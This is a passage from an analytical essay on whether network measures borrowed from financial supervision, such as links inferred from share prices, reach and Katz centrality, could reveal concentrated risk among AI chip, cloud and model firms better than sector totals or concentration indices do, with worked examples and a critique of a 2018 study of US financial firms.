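# Monitoring risk concentration in AI supply chains: sector totals compared with network measures from finance

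## Background: watching sectors and watching networks

Financial authorities supervise largely by sector, with separate rules for banks, insurers and securities firms. Sector totals, such as the combined capital of all banks, don't show who owes money to whom. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some researchers have argued that the links between firms, and changes in those links, reveal dangers that sector totals miss. A 2018 study of US financial firms tracked the share of links that cross sector boundaries and the number of firms a shock can reach. The same argument may apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies make the chips, rent out the computing power and train the most capable models, and they now invest in one another as well as trade. It is an open question whether network measures would show concentrated risk among these companies better than market shares do.

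Official concern about AI finance grew quickly during 2026. In January Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), thought the risks to financial stability moderate, though they expected AI firms to pay for more of their investment with debt and less from cash flow. By June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit about as badly as the 2008 crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when money returns to the firm that supplied it, as when a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer that buys its chips.

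Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers, the technology firms that run the biggest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, around 8% of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies. The Bank found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the UK financial system had held up, but it worries that the links between markets could spread stress in a worse year.

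### Systemic risk, contagion and common shocks

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one or a few firms damages a whole system. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), prepared for the G20 by staff of the IMF, BIS and FSB, sets a stricter test for finance. A disruption to financial services is systemic if it comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. By that test, a collapse in share prices that only makes people poorer is not systemic, but it becomes systemic if it weakens lenders until they cut credit. Much discussion of an AI bubble concerns only the loss of wealth.

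The same guidance lists three things that make a firm important to the system: its size, its links to others, and its substitutability, meaning how easily its customers can replace it if it fails. A clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, may have no immediate substitute.

Macroprudential surveillance is the monitoring of the financial system as a whole, rather than of each firm separately. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compares the system to a portfolio of securities in which each security stands for a financial institution. A supervisor of single firms cares about the worst losses on each security, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the worst losses on the whole portfolio and so has to know which securities lose value together. The two views can conflict. It is sensible for one bank to tighten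 its lending in bad times, but if every bank does so, asset prices fall and each bank may end up worse off.

Many firms can get into trouble at once through contagion or a common shock. Contagion is the passing of losses or disruption from one firm to another along a link. *Seven Questions on Financial Interconnectedness* (Georg and Minoiu, 2014) describes how one bank defaults, its lenders lose money, and some of them default in turn. A common shock hits many firms without passing between them. When property prices fall, every bank that lent against property loses, even if no two of those banks have ever done business with each other. Fire sales combine features of both. When a bank short of cash sells its bonds in a hurry, the price drops, and every other holder of those bonds takes a loss, even if it has no contract with the seller.

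Borio thought contagion mattered much less than common exposures. Single failures such as Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, or Barings had the potential to spread, but he held that common exposures lay behind most of the major crises, including those of Japan, the Nordic countries and East Asia in the late 1980s and 1990s. If he was right, a perfect chart of who owes whom would miss most of what brings financial systems down. He raised this serious objection to watching networks five years before the collapse that made the practice popular. He also observed that market measures of perceived risk tend to fall during a boom and can be lowest near its peak.

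AI appears exposed to both common shocks and contagion between firms. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper of July 2026, models firms that over-invest as they compete for a few dominant positions. Disappointing revenue would then hit all of them together, and one firm's failure could spread to others, especially in a concentrated network.

### Supervision by sector and the crisis of 2007–2009

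Both international standards and national rulebooks are divided by sector. Three separate committees write the core principles for supervising banking, insurance and securities, and each developed its principles independently, according to the *Review of the Differentiated Nature and Scope of Financial Regulation* (2010) by the Joint Forum, the committees' own working group. Basel III, the international standard for banks, and Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, both set minimum capital firm by firm. Capital is roughly what a firm's owners would have left after paying its debts. Under Basel III, a bank's capital must reach a minimum percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Sasidevan and Bertschinger (2019), in *Systemic Risk*, give 8% as the typical figure. Solvency II requires enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once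 in 200.

Some of the differences in how sectors are supervised make sense. Insurers owe uncertain future claims, so insurance supervisors devote much of their effort to how firms value those claims. The Joint Forum found that other differences had no objective justification, and that separate regimes leave gaps that let business move to wherever the rules are lightest.

The 2008 financial crisis exposed gaps in monitoring by sector. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, but Yellen (2013), in *Interconnectedness and Systemic Risk*, traced the shock of its failure that September through money market mutual funds, where companies and households hold cash, and on into short-term funding and lending between banks. Many of the firms it hurt had no direct dealings with Lehman. American International Group (AIG) was an insurer whose large losses came from derivatives, private contracts whose payouts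 depend on what happens to another asset. Without a government rescue, its failure would have imposed losses on its trading partners when they were least able to absorb them. Capital totals for the insurance sector do not show which firms were relying on AIG to pay.

Fear caused much of the damage. Haldane (2009) noted in *Rethinking the financial network* that traders believed Lehman was party to around $5 trillion of credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. The net payouts came to about $5 billion. Yellen cites a model by the economists Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek that helps explain such panics. In the model, each bank knows its own trading partners but not its partners' partners, and this missing information is itself a source of risk because the bank assumes the worst about them and pulls back its money.

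Authorities have since begun to watch links as well as sectors. The Basel Committee's 2011 framework makes the largest banks hold extra capital, and Yellen reports that measures of interconnectedness make up a significant part of the score used to identify those banks. The European Central Bank's stability review of November 2025 included a special feature on links between banks and other financial firms. But these capital rules apply only to banks and insurers, so they don't cover chip makers.

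### Firms as points, links as arrows

A network is a set of points, one for each firm, joined by links. A link has a direction where one firm affects or supplies the other. Suppose that firm A supplies firms B and C, which both supply D. A then has two outgoing links, and D has two incoming ones. A path is a route that follows the direction of the links, such as A to B to D. A firm's reach is the number of other firms that a shock starting there can touch within a set number of steps. If A stops delivering, the disruption can touch B and C in one step and D in two, so A's reach is two firms within one step and three within two.

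The direction of the arrows needs care because losses can travel backwards along a supply chain. No supply arrows lead out of D, because it supplies nobody. But if D goes bankrupt with its bills unpaid, the loss passes back to B and C, and perhaps to A. Sasidevan and Bertschinger draw the links between banks from borrower to lender, the way repayments travel, and losses follow the same arrows when repayments stop. If D also owns shares in A, the links form a loop, and it no longer makes sense to say which firm comes first in the chain.

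Larger networks have features that no single firm's accounts show. A community is a group of firms more densely linked to one another than to the rest. An algorithm can find communities without knowing what the firms do. A hub is a firm with far more links than most. Haldane explains that calm periods are a poor guide to how resilient a network with a few hubs is. Such a network withstands random failures well, since most of them strike minor firms, but it can seize up when a hub fails. Years without a serious failure at a leading chip maker are therefore weak evidence that the AI industry could absorb one.

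More links between banks can reduce risk. In a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale that Yellen describes, a bank that borrows from all the others spreads a shock thinly among them, while in a ring, where each bank borrows from a single neighbour, that neighbour bears the full loss. Haldane argues that past some threshold, or after a large enough shock, the links that had absorbed losses begin to amplify them. A rising count of links could therefore mean less risk or more, depending on how big the exposures are and how much loss each firm can bear.

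For a network measure to work, the links between firms have to be real. Some links are recorded in contracts, tax records or reports to regulators, while others are inferred from indirect signals such as share prices or news reports. Yellen judged it impossible to understand how stress spreads through finance without comprehensive data on the precise links. No authority collects such data on AI firms, so most maps of the industry rely on inferred links or on what companies choose to disclose.

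### The concentration index

The traditional tool for measuring concentration needs no links. The concentration index, or HHI (for Herfindahl and Hirschman, the economists behind it), is the sum of squared market shares. It runs from near 0, where there are many small firms, to 1, a monopoly. With four sellers that hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market,

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

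The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares. Four equal sellers would give 0.25. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. The index describes one market at a time, and whoever calculates it must first decide what that market includes.

### Who supplies whom in AI

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Hardware has stages of its own. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the fast memory those processors need. Nvidia and AMD design AI processors that other companies manufacture. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy large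 numbers of chips for their data centres and rent out the computing power. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply training data. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose models. Applications such as ChatGPT and coding assistants run on these models.

Some firms operate in several of the five layers. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) found that the big listed US technology firms operated in two layers on average in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. TSMC and ASML have stayed specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little outside models and applications, though both are building computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

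This complicates any measure that starts from layers. Amazon sells cloud computing and also trains models, so its sale of computing to Anthropic counts as a link between layers if an analyst files Amazon under cloud computing, but not if the analyst files it under models. Chips that a firm designs for its own use may never appear in a market share, because nobody sells them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) prefer to start from organisations and the relationships between them, because the layers are fairly well understood but the links are not. They call a firm upstream of another if it provides inputs that the other's AI work depends on, so one company can be upstream in some relationships and downstream in others.

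### Three things called concentration

People who worry about concentration in AI may mean that a layer of the supply chain has few sellers, that many firms rely on one supplier, or that many firms would lose money at the same time. These conditions often occur together, but they need not.

Markets with the same index of 0.30 as above can differ in how much each buyer relies on one supplier. Suppose the market has ten equal buyers. If each splits its orders 40/30/20/10 among the four sellers, every buyer loses 40% of its supply when the largest seller fails. If instead four buyers deal only with the largest seller, three only with the next, and so on, the market shares and the index are the same, but the same failure leaves four buyers with nothing. How much that matters depends on substitutability, which is low for advanced chips. Buyers can also rely on a shared supplier one stage further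 up the chain, which the index doesn't measure. Nvidia and AMD compete as designers, for example, but TSMC manufactures for both.

Firms can suffer losses at the same time even if they share no supplier and have no other link to each other. Fortune (2026), citing the BIS's annual report, reported that the five largest hyperscalers were on pace to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment across 2025 and 2026. All of them were betting on much the same future demand. Haldane saw the same pattern in banks before 2008. Each had diversified into whatever business was paying best, so their balance sheets "grew all alike". Small firms can matter in this way too. The IMF, BIS and FSB warn in their guidance of clusters of institutions that are individually minor but collectively significant because they get into distress at the same time.

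A method for monitoring AI firms should be judged by which risks it detects. For example, ten cloud companies of equal size might all buy chips from one designer and borrow against the same forecast of AI demand. The concentration index for their layer would be 0.1, which looks healthy. A map of supply contracts would show the shared designer but not the shared forecast. The forecast might leave traces in debts and share prices, but possibly not until it proved wrong.

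## Networks inferred from share prices: the US financial industry, 1993–2014

Outsiders cannot see most of the contracts between financial firms. In *Fragmentation, integration and macroprudential surveillance of the US financial industry*, Gandica, Geraci and colleagues (2018) therefore used public share prices to estimate which firms affect which others. They drew a link from one company to another when the first company's returns in one month helped to predict the second's in the next. They repeated this for every month to build a network that changes over two decades, and the result led them to question supervision by sector.

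Their sample covers banks, insurers, real estate companies and broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and for themselves. All belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some time between 1990 and 2014. Of 182 such firms, 155 had at least 36 monthly prices. *Measuring Interconnectedness between Financial Institutions with Bayesian Time-Varying Vector Autoregressions* (Geraci and Gnabo, 2018), which developed the method that the study adapts, lists the firms: 71 banks, 21 broker-dealers, 40 insurers and 23 real estate companies. Sectors are based on industry codes, so some labels are odd. Visa and Mastercard count as banks, and American Tower, which owns mobile-phone masts, counts as real estate. Firms join, merge and fail during the period, so the network never contains all 155 at once.

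Share prices can reflect connections that a list of loans leaves out. Two banks can affect each other through lending, derivatives or assets that both hold, and investors may take all of these into account when they value the shares. Gandica and colleagues call the links they infer from prices "effective" channels of distress, as opposed to the "potential" channels in contracts. But an inferred link doesn't show which kind of connection produced it, and two firms without one may still do a lot of business together.

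### From monthly returns to links

The data are each firm's monthly returns, measured as the change in the logarithm of its share price. The method first divides each return by an estimate of the share's volatility that month. The estimate comes from a standard model, GARCH(1,1), in which volatility depends on the previous month's volatility and the unexpected part of the previous month's return. As a result, a 10% fall in a calm year counts for more than a 10% fall in late 2008.

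They then fit a vector autoregression, which predicts the returns of a group of firms from the same firms' returns one month earlier:

R_t = c_t + B_t R_(t−1) + u_t.

R_t is the column of returns in month t, c_t is a column of constants, and u_t is the part of the returns that the equation doesn't predict. B_t is a square table of coefficients. The entry in row j and column i measures how much firm i's return last month adds to the prediction of firm j's return this month, beyond what j's own past return predicts. If the entry is 0.3 and firm i's return was one unit lower last month, the predicted return for firm j this month is 0.3 lower. Economists call this predictive relationship Granger causality, after Clive Granger, but it doesn't imply that firm i did anything to firm j.

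For 155 firms, the full system would have 155 × 156 = 24,180 coefficients in every month. Geraci and Gnabo avoid this by fitting the model to two firms at a time, over the longest period for which both have prices, which also handles firms that disappear. However, two firms may look linked only because both respond to a third, one faster than the other. Movements within the same month go into u_t and create no link. A crash that hits every share at once therefore creates no direct links, but one that affects insurers' shares a month later than banks' shares does, so the method cannot fully separate contagion from a common shock.

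The subscript on B_t matters because it lets the coefficients change. If θ_t stands for all the numbers in c_t and B_t, the model assumes that

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + ν_t,

where ν_t is a random step with an average of zero. This is a random walk: the best forecast of next month's coefficient is this month's. The data determine the typical size of the steps. Geraci and Gnabo defend the assumption on the ground that a tie between two firms consists of many contracts that begin and end at different times, so its strength should change gradually.

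A coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so the method needs a rule for when it counts as a link. The rule uses a Bayes factor, K, which gives the odds that the coefficient is zero in a given month. The calculation starts from a prior, a spread of plausible values chosen before looking at the returns, and updates it with the data. K is the weight the updated spread puts on zero divided by the weight the prior put there. The implied probability that there is no link is K/(1 + K). If K is 0.1, that probability is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

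Gandica and colleagues draw a link when the probability falls below a cutoff, and they test cutoffs of 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%. A higher cutoff accepts weaker evidence and so gives a denser network. The main patterns look alike under all four, but Geraci and Gnabo used a much higher cutoff, 50%, for the same set of firms. Their 2016 working paper of the same title accepted any K below 4, which allows a link even when the odds are almost four to one against it, though it gave weak links less weight. The number of links in any one month therefore means little by itself, and changes over time under a fixed cutoff are more informative.

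### Why the authors avoided rolling windows

Billio and colleagues and Diebold and Yılmaz estimated earlier price-based networks using rolling windows. The researcher estimates fixed links from, say, the latest 36 months, moves the window forward by one month and estimates them again. A short window holds few observations, so one extreme month can dominate the estimates, while a long window is slow to reflect changes in the links.

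Windows can also produce spurious changes in the measured network. With 36-month windows, Geraci and Gnabo found that AIG's outgoing links dropped suddenly in October 2011, just as the crash of autumn 2008 left the window. Network density, the share of possible links that exist, jumped above its 2008 peak in the same month. When they shortened the window to 24 months, the jump moved to October 2010, whereas a jump caused by a market event would have stayed in the same month.

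They also simulated 100 histories of 300 periods each for a network of five firms, so that they knew the true links, and tried to recover those links from the returns alone. The drifting model did better than windows when links switched on and off or changed gradually. When links stayed constant, windows did about as well, and in some tests better. Korobilis and Yılmaz (2018), in *Measuring dynamic connectedness with large Bayesian VAR models*, similarly found that a model with changing coefficients detected abrupt turning points better than windows did in daily volatility data for 35 US and European institutions.

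The drifting model also made rankings of firms by number of links steadier. Fewer than one of the ten most connected firms changed each month, compared with about two when using windows. Some of that steadiness comes from the model's assumption that links change gradually, so it isn't evidence that the rankings are right.

A more serious problem for surveillance is that the estimates use hindsight. The algorithm passes through the data forwards and then backwards, so the estimate for June 2005 depends on prices up to 2014. A slow rise in links before 2008 could therefore partly reflect prices from the crash itself. Geraci and Gnabo have two partial answers. The share price series of Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, ends before the autumn crash, and its incoming links still rose for years beforehand. In the 2016 working paper, they also repeat the estimate with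 data only up to the end of 2007. In that version, AIG ranks first for outgoing links, and Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns are among the five firms with the strongest incoming links.

This is encouraging, but the test covered only 20 firms. They came from official lists of systemically important institutions, drawn up after the crisis, with the addition of others that had failed or been bought during it. The method had to rank firms already identified as important or troubled, which is easier than finding them among 155 firms. The network in Gandica and colleagues' study uses data from the full period throughout.

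### The measures on a network of eight firms

A small invented example shows what each measure counts. A and B are banks, C and D insurers, E and F real estate companies, and G and H broker-dealers. In one month the tests find eight links:

A→B, A→C, B→C, C→D, D→E, D→F, E→F and G→H.

| Firm | Sector | Outgoing links | Incoming links | Reach in two steps | Katz centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
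| A | Bank | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.32 |
| B | Bank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.66 |
| C | Insurer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.65 |
| D | Insurer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.64 |
| E | Real estate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| F | Real estate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | Broker-dealer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| H | Broker-dealer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A firm's outgoing links measure its influence, and its incoming links measure its vulnerability. To score a sector, Gandica and colleagues add up its firms' links and divide by the total in the network. The two banks send three of the eight links, or 37.5%. A sector can score highly just because it has many firms, so the researchers also calculate the average per firm, which is 18.75% for the banks.

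A component is a set of firms connected by links, directly or through other firms, regardless of which way the arrows point. The largest component here contains firms A to F, and G and H form a separate, smaller one.

The study finds communities with the Louvain algorithm, which ignores the direction of links and tries to maximise a score called modularity. For a network with L links, modularity is the sum over all communities of

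L_c/L − (d_c/2L)²,

where L_c is the number of links inside community c and d_c is the number of link ends attached to its members. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the community by chance. At the start every firm is a community of its own. The algorithm moves firms one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises the score most, then merges each community into a single point and repeats the process until the score stops rising.

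In the largest component of the example, the division with the highest modularity puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. Each group contains three of the seven links and half of the link ends, so modularity is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. Dividing the same six firms by sector gives only 0.08, so in this network the official categories are a poor guide to which firms' share prices move together.

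The study calculates the interface share as the proportion of links in the largest component that join firms in different sectors. Four of the component's seven links do this (A→C, B→C, D→E and D→F), so the interface share is 4/7, or 57%.

Reach also counts firms linked indirectly. A reaches B, C and D within two steps, so its reach is three. C has only one outgoing link, but it leads to D, which has two, so C's reach is also three. Counting outgoing links alone would rank C below D. Reversing every arrow and counting again measures vulnerability. From F, the reversed arrows lead to D and E and then to C, so a shock at any of those three firms can reach F within two steps.

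Katz centrality is similar, but it includes routes of every length and gives longer ones less weight. The study multiplies by 0.625 for each step. From A there are two routes of one step, two of two steps, three of three steps, three of four steps and one of five steps. The score is therefore

2(0.625) + 2(0.625²) + 3(0.625³) + 3(0.625⁴) + 0.625⁵ = 3.32.

If a network contains loops, a route can go round them forever, and the total stays finite only if the weight is small enough.

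Both measures assume that the network stays the same while a shock spreads. *A multilevel analysis of financial institutions' systemic exposure* (Gandica, Béreau and Gnabo, 2020) also calculates a version of reach that follows links across successive months. It adds a firm's outgoing links this month to the outgoing links that its neighbours have next month. Suppose that by next month B has lost its link to C, and C has gained one to F. A has two links this month, and next month C has two and B has none, so A's score is four instead of three. In the paper's own example, a firm has three links this month and those three neighbours have four next month, which makes seven. This version counts links, so it can count the same firm twice. It also requires next month's network, so a supervisor could calculate it only after a delay. For vulnerability, the count goes back in time, from this month's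 incoming links to the previous month's.

The study summarises reach and Katz centrality for a whole industry by counting the firms in each sector that score at least 80% of the highest value that month. In the example, A and C qualify by two-step reach, but only A does by Katz centrality. A low count means one or two firms score far above the rest.

### Two decades of US finance

The number of firms with at least one link followed the big financial events of the period. At the 10% cutoff, it climbed to 70 in 1997, the year of the Asian crisis, and fell to 55 by 2001, after the dot-com bubble had burst. It then rose to a peak of more than 80 in 2008 and dropped to about 35 by late 2013. The number of connected banks fell steadily from 1995, while the numbers of connected insurers and real estate companies rose until late 2008. After that, the number of connected firms fell about equally in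 all four sectors.

The largest component followed the same pattern. In 1993 it contained about 50 firms, while four smaller groups had two or three firms each and about 30 firms had no links. In 2007 and 2008 it was the only component, and at its peak it contained 90 of the roughly 110 firms then in the sample. Afterwards it shrank and smaller groups reappeared. Communities changed less. They always outnumbered the four sectors, and around the crisis they became slightly fewer and larger.

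The estimates do not show why connections fell after 2008. In the version of the method paper that lists the firms, Geraci and Gnabo take a similar decline as a sign that the bank rescue and the Dodd-Frank reforms worked. The 2016 working paper attributes the decline to the market freeze after Lehman failed, and suggests that the same policies may have slowed it. The estimates fit both explanations. A missing link means only that the evidence for one was too weak, and many of these firms surely still had contracts with each other in 2013.

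In these estimates, real estate was the most exposed sector between 2001 and 2007. It received about 30% of all links from 2001 to 2009, while the other sectors averaged about 20% each, and it still ranked highest around the crisis after the authors corrected for the number of firms. They conclude that part of the risk was detectable before 2007. Their estimates do show this, but they draw on later prices.

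In the network, property companies' shares followed the shares of lenders and insurers. This is useful to know, but it places the real estate sector among those hit by the crisis. It also should not be read as an early warning about bad mortgages. According to the 2016 working paper, 21 of the 23 real estate companies were investment trusts, which mostly own property that earns rent. The sector also borrowed far less than the banks, with an average leverage ratio of 4.8 in 2007–2009, against their 32.9. The firms closest to the mortgage trouble, such as Countrywide, Washington Mutual and Fannie Mae, appear in the sample as banks.

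Banks and insurers were the main transmitters. Insurers had the most outgoing links per firm from 2000 to 2010. The authors call the two-step reach measure and Katz centrality nearly equivalent on these data, but they are inconsistent about banks before 2001. They write that only Katz centrality marks banks as substantial transmitters in those years, and then that both measures show banks as highly influential from 1993 to 2001. The month-by-month version of reach showed a cluster of highly vulnerable firms just before the crisis, which the frozen version mostly missed.

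The interface share, which is the share of links in the largest component that join firms in different sectors, is the result that bears most directly on supervision. It rose from about 35% in 1993 to about 80% by 2001, then fluctuated around that level until the data end in 2014. The pattern holds at all four cutoffs. Gandica and colleagues take it as evidence that the sectors had become more interconnected long before the crisis.

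### How much of the rise could be arithmetic

The interface share is a proportion, so a growing number of links cannot by itself push it up, but a changing mix of firms can. If links form regardless of sector, most will join two banks when nearly all connected firms are banks, and most will cross a sector boundary when the four sectors are of similar size.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose links fall at random among N firms, with n_k of them in sector k. The expected interface share is

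1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The numerator counts the pairs within each sector, and the denominator counts all pairs. The table applies the formula to several mixes. The sizes are illustrative except in the last row, which uses the real totals for the whole sample.

| Banks and the three other sectors | Total firms | Expected interface share |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 4, 4, 4 | 60 | 35% |
| 42, 6, 6, 6 | 60 | 49% |
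| 36, 8, 8, 8 | 60 | 60% |
| 28, 12, 22, 18 | 80 | 74% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 76% |
| 71, 21, 40, 23 | 155 | 69% |

Going from 42 banks among 60 firms to four sectors of 20 firms each raises the expected share from 49% to 76%, or 27 points. The observed rise was about 45 points, so with those sector sizes, the changing mix alone would account for about three-fifths of it.

A total of 60 connected firms, 42 of them banks, is consistent with the figures quoted in the paper for the early years. The comparison has to rest on those figures because the paper charts the number of connected firms in each sector but does not tabulate it. The largest component had about 50 firms in 1993, and the whole network had 70 connected firms in 1997, so a total of 60 fits. Banks received 60% to 80% of all links in the first years, and once the authors corrected for size, a typical bank was no more exposed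 than any other firm. Banks must therefore have made up roughly 60% to 80% of the connected firms, a range that includes the 70% given by 42 out of 60.

Four equal sectors match the later years less closely. The sample has only 21 broker-dealers, so 20 of them are unlikely to be connected at once. But the result changes little with different sector sizes. Unequal sectors of 28, 12, 22 and 18 firms still give 74%, and four nearly equal sectors totalling 55 firms, the number connected in 2001, give 76%.

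The starting mix matters far more. If banks were 60% of the early network, the share of cross-sector links expected by chance was already 60%, and the changing mix explains only about a third of the rise. If they were 80%, the expected share was 35%, matching the observed share, and the changing mix explains about nine-tenths. In that case, firms were already forming links without regard to sector in 1993, so there was little separation left to break down. The middle case leaves some real integration, because links crossed sectors less often than chance would suggest in 1993 and slightly more often by 2001.

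Gandica and colleagues warn that changes in the number of firms could alter their results for each sector's share of links, and they correct those results for size, but they do not correct the interface share. A full test would use the monthly sector counts and hold each firm's number of links fixed while shuffling the firms at the other end. Without such a baseline, the interface share cannot safely be compared across periods, or between finance and another industry such as AI.

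### What the result means for supervision by sector

Gandica and colleagues conclude that high and persistent integration across sectors "calls into question the current sector-based approach to macroprudential surveillance".

The level of the interface share supports them better than its rise does. If about four links in five cross a sector boundary, a supervisor who watches only insurers will miss most of what moves insurers' shares. Random mixing would give nearly the same figure, but this does not weaken the argument, because under random mixing a firm's sector is almost no help in predicting which other firms it affects. Dividing firms by sector is then a poor way to look for contagion.

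The interface share would have been useless as a warning signal, though, because it had levelled off by 2001, six years before the crisis began. The number of connected firms rose by about half between 2001 and 2008 and had fallen by more than half by 2013, while the share stayed near 80%. A supervisor looking at the share alone could not have told 2003 from 2008. The paper suggests that lower integration may help explain why failures in the 1990s, such as the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, did less damage to the wider economy. But the share had already been climbing for five years by then, and a comparison between two crises is weak evidence.

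Measures that compare actual links with possible ones did change before the crisis. In Geraci and Gnabo's estimates, the density of the network rose by 46% between the start of 2005 and October 2008. For pairs of sectors, they divide the number of links from one sector to the other by the number possible, which removes the effect of sector size. During the crisis, almost 30% of the possible links from banks, broker-dealers and insurers to real estate companies were active. These figures share the hindsight problem, but they do differ from year to year. For some purposes, the 2020 paper by Gandica, Béreau and Gnabo replaces the official sectors with communities found in the data and counts the links between them.

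Gandica and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited. They did not try to show how a network's shape affects stability, and they treated every link as equally strong. They also did not test whether a supervisor with their network in 2006 would have made better decisions than one with sector totals. They do show that one can infer a monthly network of a whole industry from share prices without seeing any contracts. Geraci and Gnabo needed about 24 hours on a computing cluster to estimate their network, which is fast enough for monthly monitoring.

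## How well inferred links match real exposures and anticipate crises

A network that a supervisor can update every month is useful only if its inferred links correspond to real exposures, or if it changes early enough before a crisis for someone to act. Most of the evidence on this comes from two methods older than the one in the 2018 study of US finance. The first tests, for every pair of firms, whether one firm's returns predict the other's. The second estimates how much of the uncertainty about each firm comes from shocks to the other firms.

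### Testing every pair of firms

Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2011), in *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk*, applied the pairwise test to 100 institutions between 1994 and 2008: the 25 largest banks, insurers, broker-dealers and hedge funds in their data. For each ordered pair they estimated

R_(i,t+1) = a R_(i,t) + b R_(j,t) + e_(i,t+1),

and drew a link from j to i when a statistical test rejected b = 0 at the 5% level. As in the 2018 study, they first divided returns by estimated volatility, but they held the coefficients fixed within rolling windows of 36 months. Hedge funds have no share price, so they used the monthly returns that the funds report.

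A test at the 5% significance level wrongly finds a link in about one in twenty unrelated pairs. A hundred firms make 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs, so about 495 links would appear even if no firm affected any other. Billio and colleagues checked this by simulating 100 unrelated return series 500 times. On average, the test linked 5.2% of pairs, or about 515, and nine in ten simulations gave between 4.9% and 5.5%. Billio and colleagues therefore treat the network as meaningful only when more than 5.5% of possible links are present.

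| Window | Links found | Share of possible links | Chance links (515) as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 583 | 5.9% | 88% |
| 1996–1998 | 856 | 8.6% | 60% |
| 2002–2004 | 611 | 6.2% | 84% |
| 2006–2008 | 1,244 | 12.6% | 41% |

The last column is an upper limit on false links, because a pair with a real link cannot produce a false one. The doubling of links between 2002–2004 and 2006–2008 is far too large to be due to chance. But the simulation tests only the total number of links, so it cannot identify which ones are false. Even in the densest window, up to two-fifths of the links could be false.

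False links also distort the interface share and reach. If they fall at random among four sectors of 25 firms, the expected interface share is 1 − (4 × 25 × 24)/9,900, or 76%. The 2018 study found a similar share, about 80% from 2001 onwards. It accepts links by a different rule, so the similarity does not prove its links false, but a high interface share could also come from errors. Each firm would have about five false outgoing links. The chance that a given firm is more than two steps away from another is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²)^98 = 0.74, so a shock at any firm would appear to reach about 25 of the other 99 within two steps.

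The usual correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Here that would require a p-value below 0.000005, and few real links could pass such a test on 36 monthly observations. Sadeghi and Feinstein (2024), in *Statistical Validation of Contagion Centrality in Financial Networks*, test the firm's score instead of each link. They work out how estimation error in the links affects a version of Katz centrality, so an analyst can check whether a firm's score is reliably above zero or reliably different from another firm's. This is a better basis for ranking firms than a raw count, though a score can pass the test and still reflect a common shock.

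### Sharing out forecast errors

Diebold and Yılmaz avoid the yes-or-no test altogether. In Diebold and Yılmaz (2011), in *On the Network Topology of Variance Decompositions*, the links are weights. They fit a vector autoregression to the volatility of the share returns of large US financial firms and use it to forecast each firm's volatility H days ahead. The forecast will be wrong by some amount, and the method splits the variance of that error according to whose shocks caused it. If d_ij is the fraction of firm i's error variance that comes from shocks to firm j, total connectedness among N firms is

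C = (1/N) Σ d_ij, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

An invented example with three firms shows the calculation.

| Firm | Share from A | Share from B | Share from C | From others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| To others | 55% | 45% | 20% | 120% |

Total connectedness is 120%/3 = 40%. Firm A sends 55 points and receives 30, so it is a net transmitter by 25 points. Firm C is a net receiver by 20 points.

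Shocks to different firms usually arrive together, and the data alone cannot show whose shock came first. The traditional solution puts the firms in an order and attributes shared movements to the earlier ones, so the results can depend on the order. Diebold and Yılmaz found that total connectedness often changed little with the order, but that the directions were sometimes more sensitive. They lean towards a "generalised" decomposition, which needs no order but makes assumptions of its own. They acknowledge that any such assumption may fail and that reasonable people disagree about which to make.

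These networks plausibly describe the course of the 2008 crisis. Diebold and Yilmaz (2016), in *Trans-Atlantic Equity Volatility Connectedness*, found that connectedness ran from the United States to Europe during 2007–2008 and in both directions from late 2008. Demirer and Diebold studied the listed banks among the world's 150 largest and found that connectedness peaked during the global crisis and each wave of the European debt crisis that followed. But an index that peaks during a crisis may not have given any warning of it. Because every estimate contains noise, even the claim that the index responds to bad news needs a test. Greenwood-Nimmo, Kocenda and Nguyen (2024) developed a resampling procedure to test this.

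### Why a common shock can look like contagion

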